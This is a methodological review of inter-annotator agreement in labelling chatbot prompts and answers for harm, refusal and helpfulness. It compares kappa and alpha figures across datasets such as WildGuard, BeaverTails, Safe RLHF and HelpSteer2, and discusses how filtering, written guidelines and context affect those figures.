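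How well people agree depends on whether they are judging the user's request, the chatbot's answer, or whether the chatbot refused. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a tool for filtering chatbot traffic. Three annotators labelled each of the 1,725 pairs of a prompt and an answer in its test set, which included prompts disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 for whether the answer was harmful, and 0.72 for whether the answer was a refusal.

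Refusals are probably easier to label because the annotator can see in the text whether the chatbot declined to help. To judge harm, the annotator has to guess what the user wants or imagine what somebody could do with the answer. The difference between 0.55 and 0.50 is too small to show that answers are harder to label than prompts, especially as the two labels may have had different shares of harmful items.

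Labels for prompts and answers are not interchangeable, however. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the prompt is harmful whatever happens next, but the exchange is safe if the chatbot refuses. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested how far the two kinds of label diverge. They took 150 exchanges from each of seven models, 1,050 in total, and had two people judge whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. These judgments matched the existing labels for the prompts on only 61% of exchanges for one annotator and 57% for the other, with kappas of 0.24 and 0.17. In most of the mismatches, a model had given a safe answer to a prompt with a "malicious" label. (Some of those labels marked attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, which need not involve a request for anything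 harmful.)

The two annotators agreed with each other much better. They gave the same label to 92.57% of the exchanges, and Cohen's kappa was 0.664. The first annotator called 161 exchanges harmful and the second called 103 harmful. These figures imply that both flagged 93, the first alone flagged 68, and the second alone flagged 10. Since the first flagged nearly everything the second did, they seem to have had much the same idea of harm but different thresholds, and a rule setting the threshold might have removed most of their disagreement.

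Mishra and colleagues also report a prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.851. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the raw agreement of 92.57%. Both annotators flagged 54% of the 171 exchanges that at least one of them flagged.

### Hard items and typical ones

One would expect agreement to fall when researchers deliberately choose borderline items. The evidence for this is mixed.

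Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built the AIMS dataset from prompts in the *WildGuard* collection. They trained a group of classifiers to predict harm and kept prompts to which these gave a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. One prompt asks for a comedy sketch about refugees, supposedly for a study of humour. Annotators wrote down what they thought the user wanted, then chose one of four labels: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. On the 225 prompts that more than one person labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55 with the four labels merged into "safe" and "harmful".

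That is the same value as for the *WildGuard* test prompts, which nobody had selected for difficulty in this way. One explanation is that prompts which confuse a classifier do not always confuse people. In about 40% of annotation pairs, both people chose "completely harmful" or both chose "completely safe". Selecting prompts with a probability near 50% may also have produced a fairly even mix of harmful and harmless ones, which tends to give a higher kappa. Writing down the user's intent first might have helped too, but the study did not compare annotators who did this with others who did not.

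Ferrao and colleagues add that most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Such disagreements can still change what a content filter blocks, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours, and a filter would let the first through and block the second.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled what AI agents did when operating a phone, in 158 representative cases and 40 borderline ones. The 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.87 for the representative cases and 0.57 to 0.91 for the borderline ones. These intervals overlap too much to show whether borderline cases were harder to agree on.

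Agreement drops more clearly in *BabelSafe*, a benchmark in 13 language settings that includes some deliberately difficult items. To build it, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took safety rules from AI regulations and used language models to generate prompts and answers that broke or respected them. Five language models then labelled every item, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. To check the labels, they showed each item in a sample, along with the relevant rule, to ten native speakers.

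Individual people gave the same label as the dataset for 88.1% of simple prompts, 82.8% of prompts in a more professional or bureaucratic disguise, 82.8% of prompts with an added attack, and 72.6% of answers. Zhao and colleagues had made the answers especially hard to label. The unsafe ones avoid openly malicious language, and many of the safe ones seem to go along with the request before steering away from it. The study had no easier answers for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the lower agreement came from this difficulty and how much from labeling answers instead of prompts.

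The 72.6% is how often people matched labels from language models, so it is not comparable with raw agreement between people. It implies that two raters judging independently would agree on at least 60% of the answers. The majority of the ten raters matched the dataset's label on 82.7% of answers. If every answer had been equally hard, with each rater 72.6% likely to match the label, the majority would have matched on about 89%. So raters probably split evenly or mostly rejected the language models' label on some answers.

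The strongest evidence that agreement depends on the items being rated comes from a study that kept the prompts the same and varied only the answers. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent 726 hostile prompts to eight models in two rounds. One pool of people rated the harmfulness of all the answers in each round from 1 to 5, with 17 people in the first round and 12 in the second. In the first round, agreement (alpha) was 0.936 on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.280 on those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the second, it was 0.912 for Alibaba's Qwen Omni and 0.276 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

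Skewed labels cannot explain all of this, because raters gave the lowest harm score only somewhat more often to GPT-5 (73% of the time) than to Qwen Omni (66%). But about 40% of the ratings for Qwen Omni recorded a plain refusal, and another 18% were in the two most harmful categories, so many of its answers were clear cases. GPT-5 almost never gave a plain refusal. It usually engaged with the prompt, and raters often disagreed over whether its answers were harmless or mildly harmful. Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit when raters choose nearby scores, was 0.928 for GPT-5 and at least 0.77 for every model.

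The high alphas may partly measure agreement about refusals. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, 89% of ratings were at the lowest level, so two raters should have matched at least 80% of the time, but the reported exact agreement is 64%. The most likely reason is that the calculation treated a plain refusal as a separate category. If the alpha calculation did the same, alpha would be higher for GPT-4o and Qwen Omni, because they refused often and refusals are easy to recognise.

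### Conversations about mental health

Agreement can vary just as much within a single subject. In several 2026 studies, clinicians or other experts rated chatbot conversations about mental health, and the agreement coefficients ranged from below zero to 0.77.

The lowest agreement values come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three experts rated chatbot answers on several factors. On whether an answer kept proper boundaries and included ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.203, meaning the experts agreed less than expected by chance, and the single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.087. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning individual chatbot replies were, with a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.31.

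Agreement was higher where clinicians filled in a detailed scoring guide. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians read conversations with adolescents and decided whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met it. Alpha was 0.55, which largely reflects agreement about when a criterion applied, since most criteria did not apply to most conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated simulated conversations with users at risk of suicide, and alpha was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). These studies used different conversations and questions, so the scoring guides may not be the reason for the higher agreement.

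The table puts the main figures side by side. A dash means that the source gives no share of harmful items with the coefficient.

| Source | What people judged | Raters per item | Share rated harmful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, from Aroyo and colleagues | Whole conversation, 16 questions | 104 | 33% | Alpha 0.15–0.22 within groups |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack, 0 to 4 | 4 | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.32 |
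| Ganguli and colleagues | Success or failure | 4 | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.49 |
| *WildGuard* | Harmful prompt? | 3 | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 |
| *WildGuard* | Harmful answer? | 3 | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| *WildGuard* | Refusal? | 3 | – | Fleiss' kappa 0.72 |
| AIMS, from Ferrao and colleagues | Harmful prompt? (borderline) | 2 or more | – | Cohen's kappa 0.55 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Does the answer comply with a malicious intent? | 2 | 15% and 10% | Cohen's kappa 0.664 |
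| *BabelSafe*, from Zhao and colleagues | Does the answer break this rule? (borderline) | 10 | – | 72.6% match with dataset labels |
| Ford and colleagues | Harm of the answer, 1 to 5 | 12 to 17 | 11% to 62% (at least "mildly") | Alpha 0.276–0.936, depending on the model |
| *SAFE-Teen* | Did the chatbot meet each criterion? | 3 | – | Alpha 0.55 |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Handling of suicide risk | 6 | – | Alpha 0.77 |

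### Many raters and few

The DICES alphas are lower than most of the others in the table, probably because of the kind of rater rather than the number. The kind usually changes with the number, since a project that needs only two or three annotators can pick people with similar backgrounds and train them together. Aroyo and colleagues recruited for variety in age and ethnicity, and their one-"yes" rule probably lowered agreement further.

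A coefficient from two raters also depends heavily on who they are. If Mishra and colleagues had recruited two equally strict raters, their kappa might have been well above 0.664, and it would have been lower if the two had differed more in strictness.

More raters make the combined label more dependable. If a third of a large pool would call a conversation unsafe and the rest would call it safe, a random panel of three would still label it unsafe by majority vote about 26% of the time. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one rater's judgment has a reliability of 0.17, as in DICES, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.38, rising to 0.67 with ten raters and 0.96 with 104. If the single-rater value is 0.55, as for the *WildGuard* prompts, three raters reach 0.79, which would take about 18 raters like those in DICES. These reliability estimates are rough because the formula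 applies to averages of numerical ratings, not to majority votes.

The share of DICES raters who call a conversation unsafe is therefore a stable measurement, even though one rater's answer poorly predicts another's. But it measures only the opinion of that pool of raters, whose majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's on 34% of the conversations.

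## Do people agree less about harm than about helpfulness?

People seem to agree slightly less about harm than about helpfulness, though some results show the opposite. In the clearest test, from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and about 67% of the time on which was safer. However, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher agreement on safety than on helpfulness.

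Judgments of harm could plausibly be more subjective than judgments of helpfulness. Two people with opposite politics can agree that a bread recipe is clear and complete, but they may disagree about whether a joke about immigrants is hateful. They may also disagree about helpfulness, such as whether a ten-paragraph answer to a simple question is thorough or too long.

To test whether people agree less about harm than about helpfulness, researchers need the same people to judge the same answers for both. Comparing a helpfulness coefficient from one dataset with a harm coefficient from another gives much weaker evidence, because the items, the raters and usually the formula also differ. Kappa differed by about 0.2 between English-language samples within the Twitter study, so a gap of that size between two datasets may have nothing to do with harm.

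### Two questions about the same answers

Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains chatbots on people's choices between answers. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. For comparison, the researchers also asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference between answers from the first round of training.

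Agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness, 66.53% for safety and 61.65% for the overall preference. These rates are not corrected for chance, but skewed labels matter little here because raters should choose the first answer about as often as the second. If raters always had to pick one, chance agreement would be about 50%, and the kappas would be about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23.

The 2.5-point gap between helpfulness and safety could be partly due to chance. The rates come without a margin of error, and if they were from separate samples, each would need roughly 2,750 pairs for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

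Model accuracy offers some indirect support for a small gap. Dai and colleagues trained one model to predict the helpfulness rankings and another to predict the harmlessness rankings, which should be easier when the rankings are consistent. On data from all three rounds of training, the models correctly predicted 73.95% of helpfulness rankings and 70.44% of harmlessness rankings. In the second round alone, however, the harmlessness model did slightly better (76.07% against 75.73%).

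Merging the questions about helpfulness and harm into one lowered agreement more than switching from one to the other did. Two people may agree that one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, then choose differently because they give safety different weight. Someone who saw only their overall preferences might conclude that they disagreed about harm. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the labels when the questions were separate, but less than 80% when crowdworkers gave one overall preference, which fits this explanation.

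Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, again collected preferences about both helpfulness and harm, for a related dataset. They combined human and AI annotation to make the labels more consistent, so the labels' consistency is poor evidence of how much independent people agree.

Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test in *SHARD*, where they trained chatbots to answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe. For each of 50 pairs of answers, three crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer and the more harmless one, or a tie. Fleiss' kappa was 0.48 for helpfulness. The paper marks only helpfulness as above 0.4, which implies that kappa for harmlessness was 0.4 or below.

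This looks like a gap in the expected direction, but most of the pairs probably did not differ in harm. The language-model judge in the study called more than 90% of pairs a tie on harmlessness, whichever chatbot had written the answers. It matched the human majority on 81.6% of the sampled pairs, so people probably chose "tie" for most of them too. With labels that skewed, a few stray votes can pull kappa down a long way. (Three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* also agreed less about harm than about most aspects of quality.)

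Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, relabelled 720 items from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a collection of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers. Half the items came from the helpful part and half from the harmless part. The 33 annotators were on a graduate computer science course, and two of them judged each item. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two answers directly. The instructions asked about "quality" without defining it, so annotators decided for themselves how much harm should count.

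Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. These figures pool the two halves of the data, so they don't show whether harm was harder to judge. But they suggest that scoring or comparing makes little difference to how much people agree. The method had more effect on which items people disagreed about, since the sets of items with large disagreements overlapped by only about 25% between the two methods.

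### Llama 2 and the opposite result

Meta's researchers measured agreement in two evaluations of the Llama 2 chatbots. For helpfulness, three annotators compared answers from two chatbots on a seven-point scale, using about 4,000 prompts. Agreement (Gwet's AC2) was between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on which chatbots they compared. For safety, three annotators rated single answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale. Agreement (Gwet's AC1 or AC2) was between 0.70 and 0.95, and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2's answers.

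Both ranges come from the same paper, but the prompts, the answers and the task all differed. Touvron and colleagues expected people to agree less about helpfulness because they considered it a "highly subjective" judgment.

The choice of coefficient probably explains much of the difference, since AC stays high when labels are skewed and most of the chatbots rarely broke the safety rules. If raters' kappa for violations stayed at 0.47, their AC1 would be 0.94 when 5% of answers were violations but 0.68 when 25% were. Touvron and colleagues similarly found lower agreement for chatbots with many violations, such as Vicuna, than for those with few.

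This boost was smaller for the helpfulness comparisons because their results were more mixed. The largest Llama 2 chatbot, for example, won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Agreement was also lowest for evenly matched chatbots like these and highest when one was clearly better.

The safety scale also partly measured helpfulness. A score of 1 or 2 meant a violation, and a score of 3, 4 or 5 meant no violation. A safe answer got a 3 if it was unhelpful or had another major flaw, and a 5 if it was very helpful. If the researchers calculated AC2 on the full scale, some of the "safety" agreement was agreement about helpfulness.

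| Source | Same answers for both questions? | Coefficient | Helpfulness | Harm or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Yes | Raw agreement | 69.00% | 66.53% |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Yes | Fleiss' kappa | 0.48 | 0.4 or below |
| Touvron and colleagues | No | Gwet's AC1 or AC2 | 0.37–0.55 | 0.70–0.95 |

### Helpfulness scores before and after filtering

Some published figures make helpfulness look far easier to agree on than harm. One reason is that researchers often remove disagreements before they calculate the final agreement coefficient.

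In the *HelpSteer2* (2024) dataset, about 1,000 annotators scored chatbot answers for helpfulness and other qualities. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers collected up to five scores per answer and kept the three that agreed most, and to 0.791 after further filtering.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare pairs of answers from the same dataset. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and to 0.878 when they also removed pairs with an average preference close to zero.

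Keeping only the ratings that agree most can create apparent agreement even when people answer at random. If five people answer a yes/no question by tossing a coin, at least three of them will always give the same answer. A researcher who kept three matching answers for each item would find perfect agreement. The effect is less extreme on finer scales, but it remains.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the items with the largest disagreements. The table gives weighted kappa for all these cases.

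| Data | No filtering | Some filtering | Most filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness scores | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, preferences | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, quality scores | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, comparisons | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Filtering can make sense for training data, since a model may learn little from a pair that annotators disagree on. But agreement figures calculated after filtering cover only the items and ratings that remain, so they don't measure how often people agree about helpfulness.

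Before filtering, agreement on helpfulness was close to agreement on harm. *WildGuard* reported Fleiss' kappas of 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful answers, slightly above the first HelpSteer2 values. The comparison may overstate agreement on helpfulness, because weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement and Fleiss' kappa does not.

Some harm ratings show higher agreement than any of the unfiltered helpfulness figures. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, and alpha was 0.799 overall, ranging from 0.534 to 0.818 across chatbots. In DICES, alpha was only about 0.17. Harm could look much easier or much harder to agree on than helpfulness, depending on which figure is used.

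### Why harm might be harder to agree on

Skewed labels can make people appear to agree less about harm than about helpfulness, even if they find both questions equally easy. Most answers from a well-behaved chatbot are harmless, while their helpfulness varies, so kappa will tend to be lower for harm. Skew can lower kappa for other labels too. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, yet kappa was 0. Skew is a good explanation for the low figure in SHARD, but not for the gap in Safe RLHF, where people chose between two answers.

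Harm datasets also tend to contain harder material. For the harmless part of Anthropic's dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke the chatbot, while for the helpful part they asked it for advice. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset and found that the helpful part covered subjects like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless part covered subjects like digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. This difference in subject matter could explain any lower agreement on the harmless part. But the studies of chatbot safety gave mixed evidence on whether provocative or borderline items lower agreement, and Safe RLHF found only a small gap between agreement on harm and on helpfulness for identical pairs.

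Crowdworkers who compared answers for harm often had to choose between two bad ones, with no definition of harm to help them. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless of two. They judged 43.7% of these to be harmful and another 44.5% to be harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable answers.

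People plausibly agree less about harm when neither answer is good, since they also agreed less about helpfulness in Llama 2's tests when two chatbots were evenly matched. HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators say that neither answer was valid and excluded those ratings, which removed some of these cases. A direct test would compare agreement on harm for pairs with one good answer and pairs with none.

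People may also agree less about harm because harm labels depend on a threshold. Two people can rank ten answers in the same order of harmfulness and still disagree about where "unsafe" begins. This seems to have happened in Mishra and colleagues' study, where one annotator was stricter than the other. The harmlessness rankings in Safe RLHF needed no threshold, which might be why the gap there was so small. However, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that agreement was no better for comparisons than for scores, although they asked about quality and used a five-point scale instead of a yes/no label.

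People may also disagree about harm because they have different values. In the audit of Anthropic's data, two annotators labelled 400 conversations acceptable, unhelpful or harmful, and Cohen's kappa was 0.50. Given how often they used each label, they must have agreed on about 70% of the conversations. In one conversation, a user asked what the chatbot thought of Black Lives Matter, and it replied that it would prefer the movement to be more careful and less confrontational. One annotator called this acceptable and the other called it harmful.

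That looks like a difference in values or politics, but other splits had more to do with interpretation. When a user asked for "the gayest thing you've ever seen", the chatbot offered a stereotype as a definition and then said it did not understand the question. One annotator labelled the reply harmful and the other unhelpful. Some disagreement also comes from people rating inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed harm ratings for pairs of related prompts and found that 11.6% of people's response patterns were inconsistent.

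### Helpfulness is contested too

There is good evidence against the assumption, shared by all these explanations, that helpfulness is relatively easy to agree on. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Weighted kappa was only 0.268, and preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs. For HelpSteer2, the paper inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their helpfulness scores for two answers. Kappa was 0.389, and preferences diverged on 24% of examples.

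The HelpSteer2 figure is more relevant because it comes from scores for helpfulness alone. MultiPref's low kappa is for overall preferences, so it may partly reflect how people weigh helpfulness against harm, as in Safe RLHF. Even so, 0.389 is lower than many of the kappas for harmful prompts and answers.

Converting scores to preferences may itself lower agreement, because it combines the noise in two scores. Suppose one annotator gives two answers a 3 and a 4, and another gives both a 4. Their scores match on one answer and differ by one point on the other, but only the first annotator has a preference.

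MultiPref could also support a much larger test of the gap than SHARD's 50 pairs. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), four people judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. Researchers could calculate agreement on each quality for the same pairs, although they would have to allow for ties if most pairs did not differ in harm.

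### How large is the gap, and when does it reverse?

Safe RLHF gives the best estimate of the gap, which is 2.5 percentage points of raw agreement, or about 0.05 in kappa. That is about a third of the drop from the helpfulness question to the overall preference, and far smaller than the effect of filtering in HelpSteer2. SHARD suggests a gap of at least 0.08, but its sample was tiny and its harm labels were probably skewed. The crowdworkers in Safe RLHF all came through one data company, so a more varied group might disagree more about harm.

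Measured agreement tends to be higher on harm than on helpfulness when nearly all answers are safe and researchers report raw agreement or AC, even if raters often disagree about which few answers are unsafe. It can also be higher on harm under alpha or kappa if harmful answers are blatant and the rest are plainly harmless.

Agreement also depends on how good the chatbots are. Two strong chatbots will rarely break safety rules and will often give equally useful answers, so raters should agree more about safety than about helpfulness, at least in raw agreement. When red-teamers attack two weak chatbots, both answers will often be harmful, and raters may find it easier to pick the one that better answers the question than the one that is safer.

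## Do clearer rules, more context or expert raters raise agreement?

Detailed written rules can raise agreement a lot, context raises it slightly, and expert raters do not reliably raise it. In the clearest experiment on rules, people given full guidelines reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 for hate speech, compared with 0.20 for people who gave their own opinion. In a large test of context, showing annotators the thread around a comment raised alpha by only about 0.035. Three psychiatrists who rated the harmfulness of the same chatbot answers had a single-rater intraclass correlation below 0.2.

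### A personal view or a written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the terms "descriptive", for projects that ask annotators for their own views, and "prescriptive", for projects that ask them to apply a written rule. A researcher studying what different groups find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company building a filter to enforce its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most projects had chosen neither approach, so the resulting labels were not a useful survey of annotators' views and did not follow a consistent policy.

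The choice affects what an agreement coefficient means. In a prescriptive project, disagreement is a problem to fix, because either someone misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear. In a descriptive project, two annotators may disagree even though both did the job properly, so kappa can at best measure how subjective the question is, not how well they worked.

To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

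| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Full guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

These kappas are unusually easy to compare because all three groups judged the same tweets. The figures imply that the less common label made up between 17% and 21% of the labels in each group, so skew cannot explain why the kappas differ. The second and third groups were also asked the same question, so its wording cannot explain the difference between those two.

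The short definition did not help. The group that had it disagreed about much the same tweets as the group that gave personal opinions, which suggests that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. In Ross and colleagues' earlier refugee survey, showing people Twitter's rule also did not consistently raise alpha. If the definition is "abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to", a reader still has to decide whether a joke is abuse and whether quoting a slur counts as using it. Detailed guidelines can settle such questions in advance, but they are long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

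A kappa of 0.78 is probably near the highest agreement a rule can achieve. Tonneau and colleagues trained experienced annotators to apply Twitter's policy and reached only 0.50, although hate was far rarer in their tweets. The benefit of a rule must also depend on the items. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators can agree very well with minimal guidelines if a dataset contains only clear cases.

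### Two months of training for BeaverTails

Annotators may need a long time to learn to apply a rule as intended. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a large dataset of chatbot answers to provocative questions was labelled for safety. A labelling company supplied about 70 full-time crowdworkers and inspected their work. The researchers then checked at least 10% of each inspected batch and accepted the batch only if at least 90% of the labels matched their own.

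The researchers rejected every batch of the crowdworkers' labels for the first two weeks. The crowdworkers were judging whether an answer was safe and ranking it against other answers in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers about whether a factually wrong answer was unsafe and about how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control.

The researchers then split the task into two steps. Crowdworkers first checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, one at a time, and called it safe only if it had none of them. They then ranked the answers. Agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15% after this change. Over two months, it rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

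Ji and colleagues attribute much of the rise in agreement to the yes/no questions. They may be right, since Hakimi and colleagues also got better agreement about anti-immigrant comments after splitting one broad question into two. But the BeaverTails crowdworkers also got a lot of feedback. Their queries reached the researchers almost daily in April and May, and the company knew that its batches had to reach 90%. It had also picked the crowdworkers from about 200 candidates, with a test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the yes/no questions.

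The rise from 60–70% to 88–92% was in how often annotators agreed with inspectors. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 81.68% of safety labels in the larger version of the dataset, where each answer had 3.34 annotations on average. Since 55.36% of the labels were "unsafe", chance agreement was about 51%, which makes kappa about 0.63. The 81.68% is consistent with the inspector figures, because two people who each match an inspector 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently will match each other 82% of the time.

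DICES, like BeaverTails, counted an exchange as unsafe if a rater saw any harm from a list, but its raters agreed much less. A long list of questions therefore does not always lead to low agreement. It probably lowers agreement less when trained raters give few stray answers and when the material is cruder. Many of the answers in BeaverTails were probably plainly unsafe, because they came from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot that did poorly in the researchers' safety tests.

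Written rules seem to have helped less with agreement on the rankings. Crowdworkers agreed 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless and 62.39% of the time on which was more helpful. If ties were as rare as the guidelines intended, the kappas would be about 0.22 and 0.25. The guidelines required crowdworkers to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. But when two answers were about equally safe, they had to look for qualities such as a more neutral stance or less ambiguous wording, and people can easily disagree about these.

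### When the rulebook runs to hundreds of lines

A rule may also become too detailed for people to apply. Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, drawing on their work at Cisco. They wrote a long definition, which they call a constitution, for each kind of harm. The constitution for harassment has more than 300 lines, including decision steps, notes on borderline cases and worked examples.

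The researchers wrote it by merging a short public description, a workbook of rulings by human reviewers, and the instructions in the company's software. These sources sometimes contradicted each other, for instance on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The researchers had to debate each contradiction and write down a ruling.

Four annotators then applied the full documents to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests for testing chatbots. Berlin and Swanda counted how often three of the four were not unanimous on whether the user intended harm. This happened in 4.3% of conversations for harassment, 2.3% for hate speech and 30.1% for non-violent crime. Raw agreement between pairs of annotators therefore averaged about 97%, 98% and 80%.

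The high agreement on hate speech is weak evidence that the rule was clear. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so there may have been few hateful requests to disagree about, and the paper does not give the share of positive labels. Non-violent crime is much broader, covering copyright infringement, drug manufacturing and hacking, so annotators had more borderline cases to decide.

Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the annotators disagreed with most of a panel of three language models, and they found two common human errors:

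- **One label per conversation.** Annotators were free to apply several labels but often chose just one. For example, they filed a conversation under financial harm and did not also mark it as non-violent crime.
- **Reacting to the surface.** Annotators flagged alarming or hostile language without working through the decision steps. Examples include death threats with no identifiable target and political criticism of public figures.

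A form that asks about each category separately, as in BeaverTails, might prevent the first error. Berlin and Swanda think that better training would probably reduce the second, but that retraining everyone after each rule change would cost too much. Their list of errors may be incomplete because they looked only at cases where people and models disagreed. A case where both misread a rule in the same way would not have been among the 91.

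They conclude that people can't hold documents this detailed in working memory, so annotators fall back on intuition. The language models, which read the same documents, were unanimous more often in all three categories. But no human group labelled the conversations with a short definition, so the study does not show whether the long documents raised or lowered human agreement. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines clearly helped, perhaps because those annotators had only one question to answer. Berlin and Swanda cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul, which found that the number of categories and the amount of training both affect agreement.

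### Can people agree on a bad rule?

High agreement under a rule shows that people can apply it consistently, but the rule may still be wrong. If a guideline defined hate speech as any post containing a word from a fixed list, annotators would agree almost perfectly but miss every hateful post that avoided those words. Whoever writes the guidelines also decides whose view of harm they contain. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the process.

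They reply that a written rule at least shows the view behind the labels, so others can challenge it. When annotators give only their own opinions, their reasons go unrecorded.

BeaverTails shows this advantage because Ji and colleagues published their guidelines, which contain rulings that nobody could discover from the agreement rate of 81.68%. The section on violence and incitement to crime lists encouraging people to take part in demonstrations as a harm, and many readers would object to that. The guidelines also count a false answer about what happened on 6 January 2021 as safe, on the grounds that the error does not involve safety, law or morality.

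The reply works only if the rules are public. Berlin and Swanda did not release their constitutions, because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail and include examples that people could misuse. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the policy behind the labels without the constitutions.

Even when the rulebook is public, readers may not know which rule produced a label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they applied to each item along with its label. A critic of the rule on demonstrations could then find every answer it had affected. The records would also show when two annotators chose the same label for different reasons, which ordinary agreement figures count as full agreement.

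### Comments with and without their threads

In most hate speech datasets, annotators judge a comment without seeing the conversation around it. To find out how much this matters, Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context*, had the same people label the same comments with and without that conversation. They sampled 100 discussion threads, containing 10,759 comments and replies, from YouTube videos about Covid-19. The ten annotators were master's students in Slovenia who had each already labelled about 20,000 English comments. The possible labels were acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent.

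In the first round, annotators read whole threads under a video. Two weeks later, they saw single comments in random order. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody labelled the same comment twice. Because the round with context came first, any benefit from practice would have favoured the round without context.

On average, alpha was about 0.035 higher with context, and eight of the ten annotators agreed more with their colleagues when they had it. The researchers report that the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats the ten annotators' alphas as independent. Each disagreement lowers the alphas of both people involved, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. The effect is also small compared with the gap of around 0.2 between the highest and lowest annotator alphas in each round.

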